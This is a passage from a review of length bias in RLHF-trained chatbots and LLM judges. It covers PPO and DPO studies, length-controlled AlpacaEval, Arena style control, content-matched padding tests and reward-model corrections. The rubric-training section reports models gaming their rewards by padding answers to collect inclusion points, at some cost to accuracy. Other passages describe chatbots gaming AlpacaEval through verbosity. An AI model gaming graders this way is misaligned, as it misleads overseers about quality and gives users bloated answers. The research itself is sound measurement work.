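On Stack, the researchers balanced the preferences by discarding pairs until longer answers were preferred no more often than shorter ones. The resulting model's answers averaged 148 tokens, fewer than before PPO, and won 57% of comparisons with the ordinary PPO model. The same approach worked badly on RLCD, where the average fell from 94 tokens to 82 and the win rate against ordinary PPO was 44%. The RLCD answers may already have been too short to cut without harm, or balancing the preferences may have weakened the training in other ways.

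Some of the published examples show what the additional words can look like. When asked which mixture a magnet could separate, the WebGPT model chose paper and plastic cups before PPO. After PPO, it correctly chose iron and aluminium nails, an answer most people would prefer, but then discussed the wrong options for several sentences. Another user asked why closing one eye made them see nothing on that side, rather than black. The trained model replied that the brain interprets the missing input as darkness, which contradicts the question, and went on to discuss depth perception and field of view. These few examples can't show how common either kind of answer was.

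### Tülu 2 against references of matched length

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) studied Tülu 2, a later family of chatbots that preceded Tülu 3 and was trained with DPO instead of PPO. They tested three sizes, each before and after DPO. They started from AlpacaEval, in which a GPT-4 judge compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with fixed reference answers, also written by GPT-4. Those references average 363 words, much longer than Tülu 2's answers.

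For a fairer comparison, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write five reference answers to every instruction, one in each 200-word band up to 1,000 words. The judge then compared each Tülu 2 answer with the reference in the same band.

| Model size | Average words | Win rate, fixed reference | Gain | Win rate, matched reference | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 204 → 283 | 3.60% → 8.33% | 4.73 | 5.84% → 9.04% | 3.20 |
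| 13B | 193 → 277 | 4.35% → 10.82% | 6.47 | 8.07% → 13.17% | 5.10 |
| 70B | 184 → 267 | 7.34% → 15.67% | 8.33 | 10.94% → 17.90% | 6.96 |

Measured in percentage points, between 68% and 84% of the gain remained with matched references. This probably overstates the share, because the matched win rates started higher, and a one-point gain is a larger improvement for a model that wins 4% of its comparisons than for one that wins 8%. A rough adjustment, converting the win rates into score differences with the Bradley-Terry formula, reduces the remaining share to 53% for the smallest model, 56% for the middle one and 67% for the largest.

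The length matching is also loose. The smallest model averaged 204 words before DPO and 283 after, both within the band from 200 to 400, so a judge that favours length could still reward the longer answers. Even so, DPO seems to have raised Tülu 2's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, by more than length alone explains. This result isn't directly comparable with the 2% for WebGPT, which is based on a reward model's scores instead of win rates.

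### Newer models trained with length control

In cleaner recent tests, researchers train two copies of the same model, one in the ordinary way and one with a reward that discourages unnecessary length, and compare both with the original model.

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, did this with two Qwen3 models. In their version, the chatbot writes a group of answers to each prompt, and training multiplies an answer's reward by a factor that depends on its length $\ell$ and the group's average length $\bar\ell$:

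$$\frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

With α at 0.33, the value chosen, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%. The results come from Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts on which an LLM judges the answers.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary training | Training with length control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 66.6 (1,139 tokens) | 85.8 (2,374) | 85.9 (1,377) |
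| Qwen3-8B | 77.2 (1,171 tokens) | 90.6 (2,343) | 92.8 (1,178) |

Ordinary training doubled the length of answers, much as it did in 2023. But the larger model gained slightly more with almost no increase in length, so its improvement on this test didn't depend on writing more. On AlpacaEval, ordinary training lowered the smaller model's score from 40.1 to 33.9, while its answers grew from 737 tokens to 1,993. AlpacaEval has a version that corrects for length, which could explain the drop if Li and colleagues used it.

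Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) found in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* that how much of the gain remains depends on the method of shortening. They trained Qwen3-4B and GLM-4.7-Flash, and gave a bonus for brevity only to answers whose quality score was already above the group's average, so brevity couldn't make up for poor quality. Total output was about a third shorter than with ordinary training and a quarter shorter than before training, but the models kept 102.0% and 98.4% of the gain in average score. When the team used Li and colleagues' method instead, a similar cut left only 75.5% and 70.2% of the gain. The token counts include the reasoning that the models write before answering, so some of the reduction may be in text that users don't read.

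Weng and colleagues' results also show that a gain at equal length isn't always a gain in quality. Their average combines a GPT-4.1 judge's verdicts on difficult prompts and creative writing with IFBench, which checks whether answers obey precise instructions. Ordinary training raised GLM's score on the difficult prompts from 28.3 to 60.2 but lowered its IFBench score from 53.0 to 40.1. With length control, the scores were 59.3 and 39.0, so GPT-4.1 still rated the trained model's answers much higher even though they followed instructions less well. Length control couldn't prevent the drop in instruction following because most of it came from the reward model's other preferences.

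Two more results agree with the Arena-Hard scores. In Nvidia's report *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), answers grew rapidly longer during RLHF until the developers added length control, which cut verbosity by 30% without a loss of accuracy. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compares two chatbots trained with different reward models. Four recent LLM judges preferred the chatbot that wrote shorter answers, by an average of 52% to 39% with the rest ties, so a preference for longer answers can't explain its lead.

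Reward models may have improved too. In *PIKA* (2025), a recent one scored five answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The answers it chose were on average only 7.5% longer than those it rejected. The longest answer scored highest on 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% by chance. Across all prompts together, the correlation between length and score was 0.31. That is much lower than the 0.55 to 0.72 in Singhal and colleagues' study, but they measured the correlation among answers to the same prompt.

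The early finding that training lengthens answers therefore still holds, but length no longer accounts for nearly all of the gain in these newer models. The main reservation is that LLMs also judged the newer preference tests, and these runs don't show whether people would agree with them.

### Training on rubrics

Length control works when the extra words add little to the reward, but training can also reward an answer directly for covering more points. Some developers now replace the reward model with a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt, and have an LLM check which ones an answer meets. A rubric for the flat loaf might include "mentions dead yeast" and "mentions a cold kitchen". Adding a sentence can earn another point and will rarely lose one. Rubric training therefore tests whether a chatbot will supply missing content when rewarded for it. This is a step in the argument for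 longer answers that only training runs can test.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way on medical questions. Its answers grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then rated them from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubrics. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, the model's answers grew from 2,067 characters to 3,444.

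| Rating | Medical questions | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 → 5.63 | 4.60 → 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 → 4.00 | 4.78 → 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 → 2.80 | 5.42 → 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 → 4.82 | 5.82 → 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 → 5.61 | 5.11 → 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 → 3.89 | 4.64 → 4.41 |

The training added missing content, but it also added padding. On the conciseness scale, which runs from 1 (extreme padding, repetition or bloat) to 7 (every sentence is useful), the answers to the medical questions went from fairly concise to below the midpoint of 4 (some unnecessary content or repetition). When the judges had the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 86% of the medical prompts, but without it they preferred the original model on 78%.

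The fall in factual correctness is harder to interpret because the scale counts errors. An answer with one or two minor errors gets a 5 and an answer with three or four gets a 3, regardless of how many correct claims each contains. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more of the criteria for added content contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false stayed about the same. Zhao and colleagues' longer biographies likewise had more errors mainly because they made more claims. The judges were also told to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Someone who needs broad coverage and can check the details might disagree with their overall verdict.

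On HealthBench, the disagreement is much smaller. The trained model met more of the doctors' criteria, which raised its score from 0.21 to 0.31, while its overall rating fell by only 0.24. The added content there was more often useful, or at least did less damage.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics encouraged long answers because they gave so little weight to restraint. About 90% of the weight in the medical rubrics was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, and only about 9% was for correctness or leaving something out. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Longer answers to the same prompt tended to meet more inclusion criteria, but length made no difference to how many of the other criteria they met. The team didn't retrain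 with a different balance of criteria, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

When a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, checked answers against the rubric, it often gave credit for points that an answer only half made or implied. The overall rating on medical questions then fell more than twice as far as with the stronger checker. In science, the rating fell only 0.31 points with the stronger checker, but judges without the rubric still preferred the original model more often than the trained one.

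Other experiments show that rubric training needn't make answers longer. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) describes models that answer questions about sound. Their responses shrank to almost nothing with ordinary outcome rewards, but grew without limit under rubric rewards with no length penalty, without a matching gain in correctness. Adding the penalty kept their length stable. When Weng and colleagues also tried a rubric reward on Qwen3-4B, their length control cut output by 28% while keeping 99.4% of the gain.

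*Autorubric* (2026) reports shorter answers after training and mentions no length penalty. The experiment used 402 prompts with complicated instructions and about seven criteria each. On the 81 prompts held back from training, the number of perfect answers rose from 21 to 30, while average length fell from 1,097 tokens to 733. The test is small, but the kind of criterion probably explains why the answers got shorter. The largest improvements were in style, phrasing and format, while some criteria about content and facts remained unmet. A chatbot can often satisfy a rule about format by cutting words, but it usually has to add words to supply a missing fact.

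## Whether correcting for length also removes real quality

Uncorrected scores can reward padding, so researchers compare answers of equal length or subtract the effect of length from the score. But if longer answers win partly because they contain more, these corrections also remove credit for the extra content.

Suppose a judge awards one mark for each useful fact in an answer and one more for every 100 words, useful or not.

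| Answer | Words | Useful facts | Judge's marks | Minus 3 per 100 words | Minus 1 per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 100 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Fuller | 200 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Fullest | 300 | 6 | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Padded | 300 | 2 | 5 | −4 | 2 |

A researcher who knows only the lengths and marks of the first three answers would find that marks rise by 3 for every 100 words. If the researcher subtracts 3 marks per 100 words, the three answers score the same, even though the fullest has three times as many useful facts as the brief one. Only 1 of those 3 marks was bias, and subtracting just 1 mark per 100 words gives every answer a score equal to its number of useful facts. With no subtraction, the padded answer beats the brief one by 5 to 3, although both contain the same two facts.

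More answers like the first three wouldn't help the researcher find the right deduction, because they would get the same marks whether the judge gave 1.5 marks per fact and ignored length or gave 3 marks per 100 words and ignored facts. The padded answer shows how much to deduct, because it has the same facts as the brief one but 200 more words, and it earns 2 more marks. Researchers can write such content-matched pairs, but the usual corrections rely on ordinary answers whose content nobody has measured.

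### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval uses a GPT-4 judge to compare a chatbot's answers with fixed reference answers. The test at first made no correction for length, because people had shown biases similar to the judge's in the data the developers analysed. Once the test had a public leaderboard, chatbots could rank higher by giving longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) therefore estimates what a chatbot's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the reference answers.

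They fitted a formula to the judge's verdicts. For a chatbot *m*, a baseline *b* that wrote the reference answers, an instruction *x* and answer lengths $\ell$:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \text{logistic}\left(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{\text{sd}(\ell_m-\ell_b)}\right)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\right)$$

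The logistic function turns the total into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The model term is the chatbot's general strength compared with the baseline, and the instruction term allows for some instructions being harder than others. The length term is the difference in length, divided by its standard deviation and then passed through the function tanh. Because tanh levels off at 1, a very large difference in length counts for little more than a moderate one.

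To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero, keep the model and instruction terms, and average the predicted probabilities over all 805 instructions. Suppose a chatbot's model term is −0.5, its length coefficient φ is 1 and the instruction term is zero. Its predicted chance of winning is 57% when its answer is one standard deviation longer than the reference, and 61% when it is two standard deviations longer. Setting the length term to zero lowers the chance to 38% in either case.

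Setting the term to zero treats everything the chatbot gains through length as unwanted. Dubois and colleagues estimate φ separately for each chatbot by comparing its results on instructions where its answer was relatively long with those where it was relatively short. If the chatbot writes more when it has more useful things to say, φ includes the value of those things, and the correction removes it. They state as a simplifying assumption that one wants to compare answers as if they had the same length.

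The estimate also requires some of the chatbot's answers to be about as long as the references, a condition statisticians call positivity. If all of a chatbot's answers are much longer, the estimate of how it would do at equal length is a guess. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check this condition. The paper suggests that this may have distorted one of its own results, a length-controlled win rate that looked too high next to the same model's score on another test. It proposes prompting such models for shorter or longer answers to fill the gap in lengths.

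The length-control formula can badly misattribute the effect of missing content to length, as Dubois and colleagues showed by attacking their own method. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The cut answers lost because their content was missing, but the formula treated the losses as an effect of shortness, giving a length-controlled win rate of 25.9% compared with an ordinary win rate of 3.7%. Limiting how much the length term can explain lowered the length-controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the ordinary figure.

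The method's main practical success is that chatbots gain much less from being told to write more. Dubois and colleagues told each chatbot either to give as much detail as possible or to be as concise as possible while keeping all the necessary information.

| Chatbot | Win rate: concise / standard / detailed | Length-controlled: concise / standard / detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% / 50.0% / 64.3% | 41.9% / 50.0% / 51.6% |
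| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% / 15.7% / 24.4% | 18.2% / 25.3% / 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% / 18.3% / 24.6% | 23.0% / 23.7% / 23.2% |

Dubois and colleagues regard these swings as a way to game the test. That is reasonable if the instructions change only the wording, but Cahyono found that assistants given a user's preference for short answers leave out content people need. Some of GPT-4 Turbo's 27-point loss under the concise instruction may therefore reflect worse answers. The correction reduces the loss to 8 points, but we can't tell from the scores whether it corrects too much or too little.

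The other evidence for the method is its agreement with human rankings. Dubois and colleagues compared AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 chatbots with the ranking on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous chatbots' answers to their own prompts. Length control raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. The improvement might be chance (*p* = 0.07), but if it is real, the GPT-4 judge's preference for length differed from the voters'. Dubois and colleagues call the Arena only a "silver standard", partly because internet users may also judge by surface features, so predicting their votes better does not necessarily mean measuring quality better.

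### Style control on Chatbot Arena

The Arena's own correction applies to people's votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced it when the LMSYS group ran the site, which later became LMArena and is now called Arena. The ordinary ranking uses the Bradley-Terry formula to give each chatbot a strength β. Style control adds terms for the features of the two answers. With length alone, it looks like this:

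$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \text{logistic}\left(\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma z\right), \qquad z = \text{normalize}\left(\frac{\ell_A-\ell_B}{\ell_A+\ell_B}\right)$$

Dividing the length difference by the combined length makes it proportional, so a 20-token gap counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The full version adds similar terms for headings, lists and bold text.

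In August 2024, the length coefficient γ was 0.267 when length was the only feature and 0.249 when headings, lists and bold text were also included. The coefficients for those three features were between 0.019 and 0.031. If *z* is measured in standard deviations, as is usual after normalization, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival's would win about 56% of votes between equally strong chatbots. This advantage is modest, but it can change the order of closely matched chatbots. Controlling for length alone moved Grok-2-mini from 6th to 15th.

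The coefficient had hardly changed by April 2025, when LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added terms for emojis and emotional tone and reported a length coefficient of 0.2381. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes later changes to the formula, so today's value may differ. In August 2025, the site made the uncorrected formula the default for its search leaderboard, because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. In May 2026, it began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons, and added two terms to correct for biases in those votes: a preference for the answer on the left, and an advantage for chatbots from the same company as the one that had written the earlier replies.

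The coefficient for the left-hand answer is a fair measure of bias, since an answer's position on the screen doesn't affect its quality. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking, also based on votes, that controls for a similar mix of features: response length, formatting and loading time. A slow answer may annoy a voter, but the delay doesn't make its text worse. A long answer, though, may have won because it included something the voter needed.

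LMSYS acknowledges that length and real quality may go together, and gives the example of a reasoning question where a step-by-step explanation makes an answer both longer and better. When its formula included only formatting features, the coefficient for lists was 0.111. Adding length cut it to 0.031, because answers with more lists also tend to be longer, so the first figure included some of the effect of length. The length coefficient could shrink in the same way if LMSYS added a measure of useful content, which the formula lacks. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomized trials of length and formatting for this reason.

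A consistently thorough chatbot can therefore lose credit for its thoroughness. If its answers are typically one unit longer than its rivals', style control subtracts about 0.25 from the advantage it gets from votes, regardless of what the extra words add. We can't tell from the votes whether this deduction removes a bias toward length or penalizes the chatbot for giving better answers.

Developers can also set a penalty for length in advance instead of estimating one from votes. HealthBench Professional does this with a fixed deduction, which the 2026 technical report for KMed-31B applies. Unlike the fitted corrections, this deduction doesn't depend on how closely length and content are correlated in the chatbots tested.

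### Making the weaker answer longer

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed which answer was longer and asked the same judges again. They used 30 legal tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief or finding the contract clauses that a change of ownership would trigger. They instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers to each task that were excellent, good or intermediate in six respects, including analytical depth, precision and completeness. Practising lawyers then compared the answers in pairs.

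The "better" answer in each comparison was better only in the sense that its instructions asked for a better answer. It was longer in 99.3% of the 1,530 comparisons, and the lawyers preferred it in 66.9%. It was shorter in only about 11, far too few for a formula like AlpacaEval's to separate quality from length. GPT-5.4 chose excellent answers over good ones 69 times out of 100.

For the second test, Yang and colleagues kept each excellent answer and had the model write a new version of the weaker one, with the same quality instructions but a higher word count. They aimed to reverse the original gap in length exactly. If the excellent answer had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,200, the new weaker answer had to have about 2,800. Twelve of the original lawyers returned and made 300 judgements on pairs they had compared before.

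| Comparison | Judgements | Preferred the excellent answer when it was longer | Preferred it when it was shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent and good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

The excellent answers went from winning most comparisons to losing most, even though their text was unchanged. There was clearly an overall drop, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 11 to 41 percentage points.

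Yang and colleagues used a simple model to estimate how much of the original preference went with length. They assumed that being longer had helped the excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter now hurt it. With *L* for the part that goes with length and *Q* for everything else:

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

This gives 13.3 percentage points for *L* and 7.0 for *Q*, so length accounts for about 66% of the original advantage over an even split. At equal length, the lawyers would have preferred the excellent answer about 57% of the time. The uncertainty is again wide, and length could account for anywhere from 44% to 94% of the advantage.

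Yang and colleagues don't treat the 66% as length bias, because longer answers may contain more useful analysis and rewriting answers to fit a word target may change their quality in other ways. A model told to write an intermediate answer in 2,800 words instead of 1,200 might well discuss clauses that the short version left out. Lawyers who preferred the longer answer could have been right, even though it was still labeled "intermediate". In law especially, good work often has to cover edge cases and competing readings, which makes answers longer.

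Other results suggest that the lawyers also used length as a shortcut. They spent a median of 1.9 minutes on each comparison, and Yang and colleagues suggest that favouring longer answers may have been one reason they were so quick. The size of the length gap also made little difference in the original comparisons. The lawyers preferred the better answer 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps (up to 337 words) and 65.7% of the time in the quarter with the largest (962 words or more). If they were responding mainly to additional content, a gap of 1,000 words should usually have mattered more than one of 200. They may have responded more to which answer was longer than to how much longer it was.

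### Should a reward model's scores be unrelated to length?

An evaluator can publish scores with and without a length correction, but a developer training a chatbot has to choose what to reward. Several methods try to make a reward model's scores uncorrelated with length. According to Dubois and colleagues, two of these methods, ODIN and one by Shen and colleagues, train a model to predict length alongside the reward to separate the two.

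*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* pursues the same goal without assuming that each extra word earns the same bonus. Its authors first train an ordinary reward model. They then train a small second model to predict the reward *r* from length alone, which gives a prediction $\hat r$. Finally, they continue training the reward model to minimize two quantities together:

$$\left|\rho(r,\hat r)\right| + \mathcal{L}_{BT}$$

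One term in the reward model's loss is the size of the correlation between its scores and a small model's predictions of those scores from length. The other is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, which is lower when the scores fit the raters' choices. Training alternates between the two models so that the small one continues to capture any remaining link between score and length. In the ordinary reward model, scores rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off or fell slightly. A fixed penalty per token would therefore have overcorrected the longer answers.

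The authors measured how often each reward model agreed with the raters, who had chosen the longer answer in 58% of pairs.

| Agreement with raters | Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary → corrected | Gemma2-9B, ordinary → corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Raters chose the longer answer | 80.7% → 73.6% | 80.9% → 69.1% |
| Raters chose the shorter answer | 56.9% → 65.7% | 47.6% → 66.4% |
| All pairs | 70.1% → 69.8% | 66.4% → 67.3% |

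Overall agreement hardly changed, so it can't show which model is better. The other two rows show that the ordinary models favoured longer answers more often than the raters did. They imply that correction reduced the share of pairs in which the Qwen model favoured the longer answer from roughly 65% to about 57%, and the Gemma model's share from about 69% to 54%. The corrected models still favoured longer answers nearly as often as the raters had, so aiming for zero correlation was less drastic than it sounds.

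The chatbots trained with the corrected scores also did better. With DPO on Qwen2.5-7B, using the corrected scores instead of the ordinary reward model's choices cut average length from 254 tokens to 174. The win rate against the starting chatbot rose from 61.7% to 67.3% without length control and from 58.6% to 62.2% with it. A judge's preference for longer answers can't explain why the shorter answers won more often. This is good evidence that ordinary reward models favor length too much. It doesn't show that the right correlation between score and length is zero, because the experiment didn't test a small positive one.

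The authors themselves doubt that zero is right, since people often want more detail. LMSYS raises the same possibility about Arena votes, and Yang and colleagues raise it about legal work.

The best argument for aiming at zero anyway is that training pushes a model toward whatever the reward overvalues. In the invented example at the start of this section, 100 words of padding gain 1 mark without a length correction. Subtracting 3 marks per 100 words turns that gain into a loss of 2. Adding useful content can still raise the score. Another 100 words with three useful facts gain 1 mark after the correction, although 100 words with two facts break even and 100 words with one fact lose 1 mark.

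Full correction therefore rewards only content that is denser than usual. In the example, that would be the right policy if the burden of reading 100 words cancelled the benefit of two useful facts. This may be true for someone who wants to know which film won a prize, but it is much less likely for someone setting up a generator, who could need a single fact about carbon monoxide that takes 100 words to explain properly. Using one target for every kind of question will suit some askers badly. *Bias Fitting* mentions a method called ALBM that analyses each prompt and adjusts the reward accordingly, which would at least allow these two askers to get answers of different lengths.

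## Tests that add words without adding content

Researchers can hold content fixed, which the usual length corrections can't do, by making an answer longer without adding anything the asker can use. They then show a judge both versions. If the content really is equal and the judge prefers the longer answer, the judge has rewarded length itself or the look of thoroughness that comes with it.

The hard part of these tests is lengthening an answer without changing anything else. The short answer about the flat loaf was "Your yeast was probably dead. Check the date on the packet and buy fresh yeast if it has passed." Someone could lengthen it in several ways.

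| Method | Example of added text | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Crude repetition | "Your yeast was probably dead. Your yeast was probably dead." | The answer looks careless |
| Fluent elaboration | "In all likelihood, the yeast that went into your loaf was no longer active when you used it." | The answer takes longer to read but sounds considered |
| Elaboration with a new fact | "Yeast also weakens within months of opening, so the printed date can mislead you." | The asker has something else to check |

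A judge who prefers the answer with the new fact may well be right. Language models write most of the longer versions in these tests, and they often slip in new facts even when told not to, because specific details are an easy way to fill space. Rewriting can also make an answer worse, for example by making its sentences clumsy. With Δ for the longer version minus the shorter one, and *b* for what the judge awards per extra word, the difference in score is roughly:

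$$\text{score}_{\text{long}} - \text{score}_{\text{short}} = \underbrace{\Delta c}_{\text{content}} + \underbrace{\Delta w}_{\text{wording}} + \underbrace{b\,\Delta \ell}_{\text{length}}$$

In a perfect pair, the content and wording terms are zero, so the longer answer wins only if *b* is positive. In a real pair, the longer answer may win because it adds a fact, even if the judge has no length bias. Clumsy wording can also hide a bias. If the wording lowers the longer answer's score by 3 points and the extra length raises it by 2, the judge picks the shorter answer despite favouring length.

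Human judgments of the same pairs are a useful comparison, because people see the same changes in content and wording as the model. If the model picks the longer versions much more often than careful readers do, it either rewards length more or weighs those changes differently.

### Repeating what the answer already says

The best-known early test is in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and inserted the rephrased list before the original. A five-item list became a ten-item list that made every point twice. A judge failed if it rated the padded version above the original.

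Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), while GPT-4 failed on 2 (8.7%). All three judges called a tie when they compared an answer with an exact copy of itself, so the failures weren't random choices. The sample is tiny and the judges are long out of date, but the result showed that some LLM judges favor longer answers even when the extra words add nothing, and that judges differ widely in how often they do this.

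Hu and colleagues, whose length-matched references came up in the comparison of Tülu 2 models, tried a cruder kind of repetition. They tripled each of GPT-4's answers by repeating the text, then had GPT-4 compare the result with the single copy. The tripled answers won less than half the time, so the repetition hurt them more than any extra length helped. But even a win rate well below 50% could include some length bias, because a careful reader would almost never choose to read the same answer three times.

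Crude repetition can't add content by accident, so *BabelJudge* (2026), a test of LLM judges in several languages, still uses it. A short program appends repeated sentences to an answer, and it works the same way in every language because it only needs to recognise where sentences end. But a judge can pass such a test and still reward fluent filler, which is the more realistic danger because chatbots trained on preferences rarely repeat a whole answer.

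### Information mass

Hu and colleagues wanted to explain why longer answers win, and proposed that a judge's view of an answer's quality has two parts. For an answer *z* to an instruction *x*, judged by *e*:

$$Q_e(z \mid x) \propto D_e(z \mid x) + H_e(z \mid x)$$

*D* is desirability, which covers correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and is assumed to be independent of length. *H* is information mass, the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. On this account, judges like longer answers because they contain more information, and length itself matters little.

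To test the idea, the researchers gave GPT-4 different instructions and had a GPT-4 judge compare the resulting answers with its ordinary ones. Long answers full of broad, unrelated details clearly lost to the ordinary answers. Comprehensive answers that covered every relevant aspect beat the ordinary ones, which beat concise answers limited to the most crucial points. Ten reward models ranked these last three kinds in the same order, with average scores of 4.09 for comprehensive answers, 3.23 for ordinary ones and 1.16 for concise ones.

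The detailed and concise answers differ in content as well as length because the instructions asked for more or less content, so this ranking could reflect either completeness or length. The answers padded with unrelated details are more informative, because they show that the judge didn't reward every kind of extra text. But GPT-4 had deliberately made those details off topic, so they are easier to notice than filler that stays on topic.

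In one example, the GPT-4 judge did favor an answer padded with on-topic filler. The user asked whether a tweet was offensive. Hu and colleagues produced a redundant answer of several hundred words that discussed context, nuance and the effect on other people. The judge rated it above a much shorter answer that made similar points, while people preferred the shorter one. A single example can't show how often this happens.

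People and the GPT-4 judge mostly agreed on the larger comparison. Hu and colleagues asked 25 researchers and professionals with expertise in language models to judge the same answers, and then repeated the comparison using reference answers of similar length. The prompt in the last row asked GPT-4 to be relevant and logical as well as detailed.

| GPT-4's instructions | Win rate with people, ordinary reference | Win rate with GPT-4 judge, ordinary reference | Win rate with people, similar length |
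|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 29.6% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 56.0% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 58.9% |

People penalized concise answers even more than the GPT-4 judge did, so the penalty can't be a quirk of GPT-4. Both people and the reward models also reacted more strongly to cuts than to additions. This could be because ordinary answers already contain most of what an asker needs, or only because the concise instruction removed more words than the detailed one added.

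When the reference answers were of similar length, people's preference for detailed answers fell from 11.6 to 6.0 points above an even split. About half of this preference was therefore associated with length, though some of that half may reflect useful content.

### Why entropy isn't useful content

Hu and colleagues' explanation depends on measuring information separately from length, and they use conditional entropy to do it. In its standard form, this measures how hard it is to predict an answer for someone who already knows the question:

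$$H(Z \mid x) = -\sum_z p(z \mid x)\,\log_2 p(z \mid x)$$

If a question has two equally likely answers, the entropy is 1 bit. If one answer is 99% likely, the entropy is only 0.08 bits, because the listener could almost certainly have guessed it. Hu and colleagues calculated their figures with a related formula from John von Neumann.

Repeating an answer adds no entropy, because someone who has read it once can predict the second copy exactly. Hu and colleagues treat the tripled answers as having the same information mass as the originals. But unpredictable text adds entropy whether or not it is useful. The baker in the earlier example couldn't have predicted the sentence about the cold kitchen, the one about yeast being a fungus, or the advice to use boiling water. All three could add similar amounts of entropy, though only the sentence about the cold kitchen helps. A string of random letters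 would be even harder to predict, so it could add more entropy despite being useless.

In their results, entropy follows length only loosely. When they had GPT-4 write to higher and higher word limits, the average answer grew more than sixfold, from 146 words to 913, while entropy rose by about a quarter. The longer answers did contain more variety, but entropy doesn't measure how much of it the asker needed.

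The split between desirability and information mass is also hard to disprove. Hu and colleagues define desirability as the probability that a judge will accept the answer, which they can't measure apart from the judge's preferences. In their theory, longer answers win because of their information mass, and tripled or rambling answers lose because of their low desirability. A judge who liked long answers but disliked obvious repetition and digressions would produce the same pattern.

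### Fluent rewriting, judged by models and people

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had both models and people judge longer versions of the same answers. To study length, they took 100 single-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena users. They had GPT-4o answer each question, then told it to lengthen the answer without changing anything else. They then had it shorten the longer version, again without changing anything else.

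The researchers compared the longer version with this new short version instead of the original answer, because GPT-4o had written both. Every rewrite adds some of the rewriting model's style, such as smoother transitions or phrases it uses often. If they had compared an original answer with a longer rewrite, a judge who liked that style would have appeared to like length. The method doesn't guarantee that the shorter version contains everything in the longer one.

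Four reward models scored the pairs. Three people also judged each pair, and the majority decided. They could call a tie, and they had to explain their choices in writing. Each person judged at most three pairs in a study, so they had less reason to hurry than raters who judge hundreds.

| Who judged | How often they preferred the longer version |
|---|---|
| Reward models, on average | 60.1% |
| People | 33.7% |
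| Reward models after retraining against length, jargon and vagueness | 45.2% |

The reward models preferred the longer version more than half the time, while people preferred it less than half the time. Both judged the same texts, so any facts GPT-4o accidentally added to the longer versions can't explain the gap unless the models valued them more than people did. This is some of the best evidence that reward models favour fluent elaboration more than people do. Three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also disagreed with people more about length than about most of the other features tested.

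The human figure of 33.7% is fairly uncertain. It represents 30 of the 89 pairs left after Bharadwaj and colleagues set aside ties and three-way splits, and a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 24% to 44%. People therefore probably did prefer the shorter versions overall, but they often disagreed with one another. The reported agreement rate of 71.9% counts a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as two-thirds, so only about one pair in six was unanimous.

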